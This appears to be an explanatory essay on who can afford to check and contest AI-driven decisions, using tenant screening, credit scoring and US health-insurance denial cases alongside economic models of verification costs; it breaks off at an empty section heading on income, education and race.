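# Who can afford to check AI outputs

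## What checking an AI output involves

AI systems score people who apply for loans and flats, help insurers and government agencies decide claims, and write a growing part of what people read. Some of these outputs are wrong. Checking an output means trying to find out whether it is right, which anyone can attempt, including the person it affects, an auditor or a newspaper. Getting a wrong output corrected also requires the agreement of somebody with the power to change the result. Both require notice, information, skill, time, money and sometimes legal standing, which together make up verification capacity. People and organisations hold very different amounts of it, and the question is whether the wealthy hold most.

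### The steps, followed through one refusal

Mary Louis, a security guard with a low credit score, applied for a flat in eastern Massachusetts in early 2021. Her landlord of 17 years gave her a strong reference, and she held a housing voucher, a public subsidy that guarantees the landlord part of the rent. More than two months later, the management company refused her by email. According to The Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), the tenant-screening program SafeRent had scored her at 324, and the management company required at least 443. Louis replied with evidence that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. The company answered that it did "not accept appeals" and could not override the screening (Bedayn, 2024, *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*). She moved to a less desirable area and paid $200 more.

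How much AI the case involved is debatable. The Guardian called the program AI-powered, but the company marketed it as "rules-based", and its lawyers argued that landlords made the final decision. The refused tenant faces much the same obstacles whether or not the program counts as AI.

Louis at least knew that somebody had refused her. A person whose application an algorithm ranks too low for anyone to read may hear nothing at all. Even a plain refusal can leave it unclear who made it. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) describes an Italian woman who applied for a loan through a portal for BancoPosta, a postal banking brand, when the lender was in fact Deutsche Bank. She complained to the data protection authority about how the bank had handled her details in January 2024 and got a decision in October 2026. (Whether software made the lending decision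 is not known.)

She also has to learn that an automated system played a part. Louis found this out from the refusal email, but people often get no such notice, according to The Guardian. Some legal rights depend on whether a decision was automated, and someone who doesn't suspect that it was will not invoke them. European Union law, for example, restricts automated decision-making. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines this as a decision about a person taken by technical means without meaningful human involvement. A journalist or a regulator can sometimes act on her behalf, since either can look across many cases, and Rijo cites an €825 million fine on Uber over automated decisions.

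Checking an output also requires the reasons for it and the data behind it. Louis received an 11-page report that gave her score and the word "decline" but did not explain how SafeRent had calculated the score or weighted its inputs. Her lawyer said that landlords did not know either. An Austrian case shows how hard it can be to get an explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She asked for the logic behind the assessment so that she could understand it and, as Taylor Wessing (2025) puts it, correct its basis if necessary. The EU's Court of Justice eventually ruled that the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for her to see which of her data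 it used and how. The court explained in *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025) that simply handing over an algorithm would not meet that standard, but that telling her how much different data would have changed the result might. If a firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the customer may see. Germany's top civil court has since rejected a blanket claim of trade secrecy by the credit bureau SCHUFA, as Rijo (2026) reported in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*.

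Once the reasons are known, somebody has to judge whether they are wrong. Louis could do part of this herself because she knew a fact that the score left out. The program "didn't know I always pay my rent", she told The Guardian. But she could not easily judge whether card debt predicts missed rent among voucher holders, which takes a statistician with thousands of records. A patient refused a treatment similarly depends on a doctor to judge the reasons.

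Contesting a decision means formally asking for a change, by appeal, dispute, complaint or lawsuit. That requires a forum, and the management company offered none. Louis and another tenant, Monica Douglas, therefore brought a federal lawsuit in 2022 on behalf of a class of more than 400 Black and Hispanic voucher holders. Douglas had first appealed her own rejection alone and lost. By her account, a tenants' group then helped her write a second appeal, and the property manager accepted her. Her rental history had not changed between the two appeals. In American medicine, this kind of help usually comes from the billing office of the doctor or hospital. *Variation in medical claim denials* (Weinreb and Landon, 2026) notes that the costs of appealing fall largely on these providers. A patient whose doctor has a good billing office may never learn that there was a decision to contest.

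After a successful challenge, someone still has to carry out the correction. The Austrian customer had a final court ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but she had to go to another court to have it enforced. That court asked the EU judges what the firm must do. Louis's suit ended in November 2024 with a settlement of more than $2.2 million and no admission of fault. By then she had lived elsewhere for years, and nobody ever corrected the output she had set out to challenge.

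### One output, a whole system, a public claim

The lawsuit changed the system. According to the law firm Cohen Milstein, under the five-year settlement SafeRent will not show scores for applicants with housing vouchers anywhere in the United States. An outside body must validate any new score SafeRent develops for them.

The useful evidence for checking a single output is in one person's file, and often in her memory. An audit examines a system's behaviour across many people, which can reveal faults that no single output shows. Louis could show that her score of 324 was a poor guide to her own reliability, but no one could tell from one score whether SafeRent marked down Black and Hispanic voucher holders as a group. A system that passes an audit with a low error rate still makes errors, and passing the audit doesn't help the people who receive them.

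Checking a public claim, such as an invented statistic in an AI-written article, doesn't require access to private files. But the harm is spread thinly across all the readers, so it may not be worth any one reader's time to spend an afternoon checking.

The SafeRent settlement also has some features of what economists call a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. A voucher holder in Ohio benefits from the change without having contributed to the suit or heard of it, and her benefit takes nothing from anyone in Massachusetts. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, want policymakers to treat the infrastructure of verification as a public good because computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to automate, while people have limited time to verify the results. The public-good description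 fits some kinds of checking much better than others; a successful appeal over one person's medical bill mainly helps that person.

### Credence goods

Judging quality is a problem in many markets that don't involve AI. Following Phillip Nelson's 1970 work, economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can inspect before buying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which she can judge after using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use.

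Car repair is the standard example. If the car runs again, the owner knows that the repair was sufficient, but she can't tell whether it was necessary or whether a cheap adjustment would have worked. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) attributes this problem to the seller having expertise that the customer lacks and to the same seller both diagnosing the fault and selling the fix, because splitting the two jobs costs more. The customer can get a second opinion, but that has its own drawbacks. In medicine, it can require another invasive procedure.

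Customers' expertise seems to change how sellers treat them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This is only suggestive, because doctors may differ from their patients in health or in willingness to have surgery. Chiu and Karni describe clearer evidence from a field experiment with taxis in Athens, where drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the route on significantly longer detours.

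Many AI outputs are hard to judge even after use. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a rash and recovers does not learn whether the advice helped. Erlei (2025) argues in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* that a language model people consult for expert knowledge becomes an expert whose expertise they cannot adequately evaluate. Landlords bought SafeRent's scores, but errors in them harmed applicants. A landlord who accepts a tenant eventually finds out whether she pays, but one who rejects an applicant never learns whether she would have paid, so landlords do not complain about mistaken refusals.

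Erlei also ran a laboratory market that suggests what might replace checking. Buyers had either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the expert knew which. The cheap treatment fixed only the small one. When both buyers and experts were human, making experts liable for solving the problem made the market more efficient, but letting buyers see which treatment they had received did not. This was a one-shot game for small stakes, but the result makes sense. Seeing the treatment is of limited use to buyers who can't tell which one they needed, and liability protects them even so.

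### How modest gaps multiply

The steps form a chain, and a simple formula describes it:

share of errors corrected = chance of noticing × chance of contesting × chance of winning

Noticing an error includes getting the reasons for the output, judging them, and coming to believe that the output is wrong. The chance of contesting is measured only among noticed errors, and the chance of winning only among contested ones. A win counts only if somebody carries out the decision. The numbers below are invented.

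| | Notices | Contests | Wins | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-placed group | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 12% |
| Worse-placed group | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5% |

The better-placed group has nearly five times the share of its errors corrected, although it is no more than two and a half times as likely to get through any single step. The groups differ least in their win rates, which are the easiest figures to collect. If the worse-placed group had the other group's chance of winning, the share of its errors corrected would rise from 2.5% to 3%. With the other group's chance of contesting instead, that share would rise to 6.25%.

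The idea is older than AI. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the development of a dispute into naming (seeing that an experience was an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). The paper argues that most cases drop out early, at stages where no court keeps a record. It also argues that legal aid and small claims courts may widen the inequality they are supposed to reduce, because help that arrives only at the late stages goes to people who have already got that far. The legal scholar Kritzer builds on this work in describing lawsuits as the product of a series of stages and barriers.

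Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that free lawyers raise both groups' chance of winning by half. The shares corrected rise from 12% and 2.5% to 18% and 3.75%. The ratio stays the same, but the gap grows from 9.5 percentage points to 14.25. The worse-placed group is still better off than before, so this supports earlier help more than it counts against free lawyers.

### Reading a win rate

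Real data rarely come in the form the formula needs, because nobody has a list of all the errors. Weinreb and Landon use three observable measures. The appeal rate is the share of denials that someone contests, and the win rate is the share of contested denials that end in payment. Their product, the overturn rate, is the share of all denials that end in payment.

The win rate on appeals can differ widely from the error rate across all cases, because people choose which cases to contest and tend to choose those with good evidence and a lot at stake. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, patients contest 100 of them, and 80 of those win, a win rate of 80%. If the other 900 refusals were wrong at the same rate, the insurer was wrong 800 times. If only a tenth of them were wrong, the total is 170, with the same appeal statistics.

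We also can't assume that the uncontested refusals were mostly right. Some people give up because their case is weak, and others because they never understood the letter or, like Louis, had already given notice on their old home and needed somewhere to live. A person who is right may still decide that a challenge isn't worth the trouble. A successful challenge doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable either, since a reviewer may pay because a missing document has since arrived.

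The solution is to measure the error rate in a way that does not depend on who complains. Felstiner and colleagues give a medical example. If 30% of people exposed to a given dose of radiation will develop cancer, and only 10% of an exposed population know that they are ill, then two thirds of the injuries have gone unnoticed. A researcher can then ask whether those who know have had more schooling. For automated decisions, the equivalent is an independent review of a random sample of all decisions, whether or not anyone contested them.

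### Where the inequality could lie

The claim that checking AI outputs is a privilege of the wealthy could mean that poorer people check and contest outputs less often, that they win less often when they do contest, or that they receive more wrong outputs to begin with. Each needs its own evidence. A difference in contest rates is weak evidence unless the two groups faced similar decisions. Win rates depend on which cases people choose to contest, so a group that contests only its strongest cases may appear to do better. Testing whether poorer people receive more wrong outputs requires a measure of error that doesn't come from appeals.

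Weinreb and Landon compared American insurance claims from 2019 for safety-net providers, who treat the most low-income patients, with claims for all other providers. They counted a resubmitted claim as an appeal and weighted claims by value. Insurers initially denied 13.6% of safety-net providers' billing for the services of doctors and other clinicians, against 9.2% for other providers. Safety-net providers also got a smaller share of their denials overturned, 46.2% against 51.3%, and ended with 7.3% of their billing denied, against 4.5%. If they had matched the others' overturn rate, the figure would still have been 6.6%, so about three quarters of the final gap came from the initial denials. In hospital outpatient care, safety-net providers also had slightly more billing denied at first, but they got a larger share of denials overturned and ended with less of their billing denied than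 other providers.

None of this shows how many of the denials were mistakes or how many involved an algorithm. Weinreb and Landon could not see the reasons for the denials. They leave open whether safety-net providers have weak billing offices, poor bargaining power or patients with patchier coverage, or bill for more care that an insurer is right to refuse.

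## When a check is worth its cost

A billing office can profitably contest small denials that a patient acting alone would do better to accept. Leaving aside everything but money, a person should contest a decision when

s × L > c

where s is the chance that the check changes the outcome, L is the loss it would recover, and c is the cost of checking and contesting. The left-hand side is her verification budget, the most that it pays her to spend.

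### The same claim at two prices

Suppose an insurer refuses a $500 claim and a challenge has a 40% chance of success, so the expected gain is $200. A first-time claimant has to understand the refusal letter, find the right form, get a statement from her doctor and wait on the phone. If this takes 12 hours and her time is worth $20 an hour, the challenge costs her $240, which is more than the expected gain, so she gives up. An office that spends $60,000 a year on 2,000 such claims pays only $30 for each, so it contests them all, even though its evidence and its chance of winning are no better than hers.

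The claimant would need to have lost more than $600 for a challenge to pay off, while for the office a loss of $75 is enough. Errors between those two amounts get contested only if an office handles them. But if the office's costs stay at $60,000 regardless of how many claims it handles, it needs 300 claims a year to break even.

Whether a challenge is worth starting also depends on when the claimant learns if she is right. Suppose she would know for certain after the first two of her 12 hours. Those two hours cost her $40, and she spends another $200 to recover $500 only if she knows she will succeed. Her expected gain is now 0.4 × $300 − $40 = $80, so the challenge is worth starting. A clear explanation of a refusal can therefore change who contests it, even if the total work and the chance of winning stay the same.

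Real claimants care about more than money, and few know their chances. Someone may appeal out of anger, or drop a strong case because she can't face another phone call. The formula still helps show which differences between people could matter.

### Why time alone would favour the poor

If people differed only in how much their time is worth, rich people would contest less. Contesting takes 12 hours, so someone who earns $10 an hour gives up $120 and would contest the $500 refusal. Someone who earns $100 an hour gives up $1,200 and would contest only a loss of more than $3,000. The income gap in health insurance appeals suggests that richer people contest more. If so, something else must outweigh the value of their time.

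If the person on $100 an hour knows from experience how to deal with insurers and needs only 90 minutes, her cost falls to $150 and she contests. Hourly pay can also be a poor measure of what an hour on the phone costs. A salaried employee can often call an insurer during the working day without losing pay, whereas a shift worker may lose wages or have to call when the office is closed. Some challenges also require money upfront for a fee or an independent report, so a claimant without savings may be unable to pursue one that would bring in more than it cost.

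Richer people may have more to recover, because they take out bigger loans and insure more expensive property. With $5,000 at stake, the expected gain is $2,000, so even the person who needs 12 hours at $100 an hour should go ahead. Beliefs also matter, since the claimant who earns $10 an hour gives up if she thinks her chance of winning is 20%. She then expects to gain $100 for $120 worth of time.

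The remaining option is to hire someone else to do the work. A lawyer who takes a third of any money recovered, and nothing if the client loses, can expect $67 from the $500 claim. At $300 an hour, that pays for 13 minutes of work. An office that handles each claim for $30 could cover its costs with the same fee. This kind of help is therefore likely to be available for small claims only when someone handles them in bulk.

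### Repeat players

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter built a theory of who wins in court around this difference in volume. He divided the parties into repeat players, who conduct many similar cases over time, and one-shotters, who go to court only occasionally. One-shotters often "lump it", meaning they do nothing about a grievance. According to Advicenow's summary of the essay, some lack information or access, and others judge that the gain is too small or the cost too high.

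Besides low start-up costs, the repeat player has other advantages, which Galanter summarised a year later in *Afterword*. It can structure the transaction in advance, for example by writing the contract. It has informal relations with the people who run the courts, and its threats and offers are credible because it will be back. It can choose the strategy that works best over a series of cases, even if that means losing some of them. It can also try to change the rules, through politics and through its choice of which cases to settle and which to fight.

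That last advantage changes L in the formula. If a ruling on one $500 claim would add $50 to the cost of each of 2,000 similar claims a year, the insurer has $100,000 a year at stake, while the claimant still has $500. The insurer might reasonably spend far more than $500 to win, or pay the claimant in full to avoid a ruling.

Galanter compared the theory with figures from American courts, treating organisations as repeat players and individuals as one-shotters. The match is rough, but a national survey of 2,064 people supports it. Apart from buying property and getting traffic tickets, hardly anyone had faced the same kind of legal problem four or more times.

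The largest set of cases came from Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee. Organisations (businesses and government bodies) won complete victories in 65% of their cases against individuals, while individuals did so in 20% of their cases against organisations. Individuals also sued organisations much less often than organisations sued them. Out of every 100 cases filed, 26 ended in complete victory for an organisation suing an individual and 2.8 in complete victory for an individual suing an organisation.

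These numbers fit the theory but don't test it very well. A company that sues over an unpaid bill may just have a stronger case than a customer who sues the company. Organisations did better within almost every common type of case, which partly answers this objection, but cases of the same type can still differ in strength. Galanter acknowledged having no direct evidence that strategic advantages caused the pattern.

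Suing is relatively cheap in small claims courts, but who sues whom varies by place. In two Florida counties, organisations suing individuals accounted for 75% of cases and individuals suing organisations for 5%. A low fee makes suing cheaper for both, but a company with hundreds of debts to collect has more use for it than someone with one complaint. In Boston, however, individuals suing organisations accounted for 36% of cases and organisations suing individuals for 29%.

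*Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* later reported a similar ranking, with governments generally winning more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals. But governments and businesses also tend to have more money than individuals, so the ranking doesn't show which advantage matters. *A Classic at 25*, a reply to Galanter, argues that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing is important to litigation, and that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do so well in the rest of social life.

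Who has verification capacity depends on whether volume or money matters more. A wealthy patient with one denied claim is a one-shotter, and a tenants' union with little money can be a repeat player. Galanter thought organising one-shotters into groups was the reform most likely to bring about other changes. If money matters more, organising will help mainly by pooling it.

### When the firm checks

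The firm that uses an AI system can also check its outputs before anybody suffers from them. Catalini and colleagues model when this happens in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) The model treats the economy as a range of tasks, each of which has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The first is

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

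so doubling the computing power halves the cost. Firms automate a task once this falls below the wage they would otherwise pay. The cost of having an expert check the result is

cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

Here w is the price of the expert's time, S is her stock of experience, and t is the feedback latency, the time until we know whether the output was right. A programmer learns about a compiler error in milliseconds, but an investor in start-ups may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. In the model, the cost includes the whole wait, even if the inspection takes an hour, because the checker remains responsible for a mistake until it is discovered. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often foresee the result.

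Experience also raises the expert's pay. Catalini and colleagues consider the case in which pay (w) grows in proportion to experience (S) raised to some power above 1. If the power is 1.5, an expert with twice the experience earns 2.8 times as much, and each of her checks costs 1.4 times as much even though she works faster. The best checkers are then too expensive for most tasks.

The firm checks an output if doing so costs less than the firm's verification budget. The two comparisons divide tasks into four groups, to which the paper gives these names:

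| | Cheap enough to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Because computing power grows faster than human experience, the model predicts that the runaway risk zone, where firms use AI for work they can't afford to check, will expand. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI checkers would solve this, since they may share the blind spots of the systems they check. Automation may also remove the junior jobs in which people learn to become checkers. The paper cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with the prediction, but it does not measure how well anyone can check.

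*VEX-Bench* (2026) provides more direct evidence that checking can cost far more than producing. It compared the cost of generating misinformation articles with AI to the cost of checking them with an AI agent. The cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it cost over 20 cents. Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost on average. But whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much harm the error would do, not on how little the article cost to produce. A newspaper could easily justify spending 20 cents to avoid printing a false story, while a reader who glances at the headline might not.

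### Who pays for the errors

The most a firm will spend on checking AI outputs depends on how much of the harm from errors it bears. Suppose one in ten of a company's automated refusals is wrong, and each wrong refusal costs the applicant $500. The average harm is $50 per refusal, so a $20 check that catches every error is worth making. A company that bears all the harm will make the check, but one that bears only a tenth of it will spend at most $5 per refusal and let the errors through.

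Catalini and colleagues therefore expect expert checking where liability is high, as in healthcare, financial services and defence, but little of it where enforcement is weak or where many people each suffer a small loss.

A footnote in the paper derives the general result. Each of many firms chooses how much effort to put into checking, and every extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The firms' combined effort increases the share of AI work that humans can verify, because it produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use. Each firm stops at the point where

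marginal cost of effort = θ × marginal harm avoided

where θ is the fraction of the harm to society that the firm bears. A planner who cared about everybody would set θ to 1. A smaller θ makes the right-hand side smaller, and since marginal cost rises with effort, the firm stops sooner. When θ is zero, it makes no effort at all.

This fraction combines two problems. A firm may avoid paying for the harm its own systems cause, which stricter liability could correct. It also gets no reward when its tools help other firms avoid harm, and stricter liability would not change that. The second problem also arises in science, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026). Every reader who wants to verify a paper has to reconstruct its argument, so an author who makes a paper a little easier to check saves time for all of them, but most of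 the benefit goes to people other than the author.

A firm that wants AI outputs checked still has to get its staff to check them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. If she finds an error, she has to redo the task herself, so careful checking can add to her work beyond the time she spends looking. Small changes in her ability or the AI's can make her switch abruptly from checking its work to accepting whatever it produces. The model treats her employer's interests separately, and the employer may prefer that she keep checking.

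When buyers stop checking, careful producers suffer too. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that people who spent years learning their work must then compete on price with output that cost almost nothing to make. Some leave the market, and the average quality of the remaining work falls. Catalini and colleagues predict the same for AI services if buyers can't tell which firms have checked their systems.

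### Will a few firms do the best checking?

Catalini and colleagues also predict that high-assurance checking may become concentrated in a few large firms. A company that guarantees the work of AI systems needs enough capital to pay when they fail, and good records of past results to keep its checking costs down. The top experts may therefore gather in the few companies that can insure the most work. Other buyers would get what the paper calls "best-effort automation".

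This prediction has weaker support than the under-supply result because Catalini and colleagues argue for it mostly in words and leave the full formal treatment to a later version of the paper. They also describe an opposing effect, which is that outside researchers can test safety claims for themselves when developers release a model's weights.

A different theory gives another reason to doubt that checking will move to specialist guarantors. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that an organisation keeps review and sign-off in-house when outputs are expensive to verify or when it cannot transfer responsibility for them. For instance, a hospital that remains answerable for a diagnosis would still need its own doctors to review the AI's suggestions. Both this argument and the prediction it challenges are theoretical.

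If a few large insurers dominated the market, protection could become easier or harder to afford. A large insurer can spread the cost of experts over millions of customers, so it might offer protection to people who could never hire an expert themselves. It might also use its market power to charge them more.

### Testing the model

Catalini and colleagues do not fit their model to data. They take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and at least one prediction depends on a number they don't estimate. Their core model holds experts' pay fixed, so investing in their experience makes checking cheaper. If pay rises faster than experience, as in their extension, the same investment makes checking more expensive.

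The formula for checking costs also fits some decisions badly. No one ever learns whether a rejected tenant would have paid the rent, so the feedback latency is infinite, and the formula, taken literally, implies that no amount of expertise makes the refusal practical to check. Yet Mary Louis's rent records were good evidence of whether she would have paid. Similarly, a reviewer can often check an insurance refusal against the policy and the medical file without waiting to see what happens to the patient.

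Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, liked many of the paper's ideas. But in *Import AI 447*, Clark (2026) asked whether the paper was "theory slop", because the economic theory seemed to him to be there more for show than to support the argument. He suspected that AI had written some of the text, but admitted that there was no real way to know. (The paper thanks four AI models for their help.) The under-supply result, at least, follows without elaborate theory from the ordinary point that people take too little care when others bear part of the harm.

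*Theory Slop*, an unsigned blog post drafted with AI, makes more specific objections. It points out that doctors, lawyers and engineers already risk their careers if they sign off on unchecked work, so doing so would be irrational. This fairly limits the paper's claims, but it fits the model, in which such penalties raise the budget for checking. The post also argues that an AI as capable as the one the paper imagines would not need humans to check it. But people who can't yet tell a reliable system from an unreliable one still have reason to check. They should check less as they gain confidence, and in the model firms do spend less on checking AI that is better aligned with what people want.

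Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview with Catalini, raises the concern that the theory mainly describes technology work. He replies that the effects appear first in software because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests. He expects them to spread to legal work, medical triage and journalism as AI makes more of that work measurable. If software differs from other work in these ways, evidence from programming may be a poor guide to benefits or insurance decisions.

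For questions about wealth, the model's biggest gap is that the verification budget belongs to the firm that deploys the AI. The model leaves out the person who receives a refusal and has to decide whether to spend 12 hours fighting it. We can use it to explain why a defence contractor would check its systems more carefully than a tenant-screening company, but not to determine whether a rich tenant is better able to contest a score than a poor one.

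The two decisions affect each other, though, because successful challenges make firms pay for their errors. Suppose a company pays for 12% of the $500 errors it makes against well-placed customers and 2.5% of those it makes against everyone else. If it faces no other penalty, an error costs it $60 on average in the first group and $12.50 in the second. The company then has nearly five times as much reason to prevent errors against the customers who are already best at getting them corrected. If companies respond to this incentive, everyone else could face a higher error rate.

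## Appeals against health insurance denials

American health insurers can deny coverage before treatment, by withholding a required advance approval (a prior authorization denial), or afterwards, by declining to pay the doctor's or hospital's bill (a claim denial). A claim denial leaves the doctor unpaid for work already done. After a prior authorization denial, the doctor has lost only a possible sale, but the patient goes without the treatment unless she can pay for it herself.

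*How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, from the health policy foundation Commonwealth Fund, cites research in which only 5% of denials were about whether care was medically necessary. Most involved excluded services, missing referrals or authorizations, administrative problems, or reasons the insurer did not specify.

Insurers can use algorithms at several points in deciding a claim. The simplest software rejects a claim when the treatment code doesn't match the diagnosis code. Other systems predict how much care a patient should need, or compare a doctor's request with the coverage rules and recommend a decision. A lawsuit against Cigna alleges that the insurer's PxDx system let Cigna doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. A person usually signs off on the result, so a patient can't tell from the denial letter how much of the decision the software made.

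A patient with private insurance can appeal in two steps. In an internal appeal, the insurer must reconsider its own decision. If it still refuses, she can ask for an external review by an independent third party, whose decision the insurer must accept. But federal rules allow external review only when the denial is based on medical necessity. If the 5% figure is typical, 19 out of 20 denials cannot reach an independent reviewer, and the win rate at external review does not cover them.

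### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. He was insured by UnitedHealthcare through Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), his family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate now leads a class action that began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

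The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care she will need. Such a prediction could be accurate on average and still be wrong for someone who heals slowly, so much of its effect on patients depends on how staff use it. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites press reports of internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline.

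The complaint about nH Predict alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but contested only about 0.2% of denials. News stories often report the first figure as the tool's error rate. If both figures are correct, patients appealed 20 of every 10,000 denials and won 18, so 0.18% of all denials were overturned. Because people choose which denials to contest, these figures don't show whether the other 9,980 were right. No court has ruled on either figure.

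Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023, according to figures Potter cites. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, leaving about 2.8 million unappealed. They won more than 80% of the appeals, so about one denial in ten was reversed.

The case has moved slowly. A judge allowed part of it to go ahead in February 2025 (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The surviving part is mainly a contract dispute. UnitedHealth's plan materials stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company relied on an algorithm instead (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a wide range of internal documents about its use of AI in claims (ArentFox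 Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*), documents that no patient could have obtained through an ordinary appeal.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers say that members overpaid for their insurance because they would have paid less if they had known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company add this defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The motions to certify a class were still to come.

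Under the overpayment theory, every member of the class lost something, whether or not the insurer ever refused her care. This makes it practical to sue over losses that are too small for individuals to pursue. It also means that the plaintiffs could win without anyone establishing how many of the denials were wrong. (They have an alternative theory, which seeks compensation for breach of the coverage terms.)

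### WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require prior authorization for only a few services. A trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model changed this on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, hired private technology companies to review the requests and invited them to use AI. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gives an estimate of 207,500 people affected in the first year.

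The companies earn a percentage of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes two safeguards: a human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also cuts the pay of companies with low quality scores, but only by 5–10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency.

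The second safeguard deters more errors when more patients appeal. If people contested WISeR denials as often and as successfully as Medicare Advantage patients did in 2023, a company would lose its fee on about a tenth of its denials and keep it on the rest, including any wrong ones that nobody contested.

The released records do show high numbers of denials and poor administration. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a second batch of over 800 pages, which includes letters in which CMS criticised its contractors. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days, when the company was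 supposed to decide within three. It had learned that Zyter, the Arizona contractor, had sent no decision letters. It also wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". It is hard for patients to contest a decision when the letter is blank or never arrives.

The contractors mostly blamed a rushed start. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter said that its technical problems had not affected the clinical reviews. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that any patient lost needed care. In a feedback survey, providers did report harm from delays, and one described patients calling in tears while waiting for pain procedures. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals by their trade association found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

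The AI's role in this is also unclear. CMS says licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. EFF replies that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. That is plausible, but the records released so far reveal little about how the systems work. One contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

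A count of denials would not include the extra travel and delay that preapproval can cause. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who used to drive two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February, he arrived to learn that he now needed preapproval. He returned about a month later and got the injection, after 10 hours on the road in total. His clinic then asked him to make another trip to fill in a form about how he felt, and he has not gone.

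WISeR's legal position is uncertain. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that the notice launching WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress first. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the rule. The trial is due to run until the end of 2031, and the temporary spending law that has left it running expires on 11 December 2026.

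### Income, education and race

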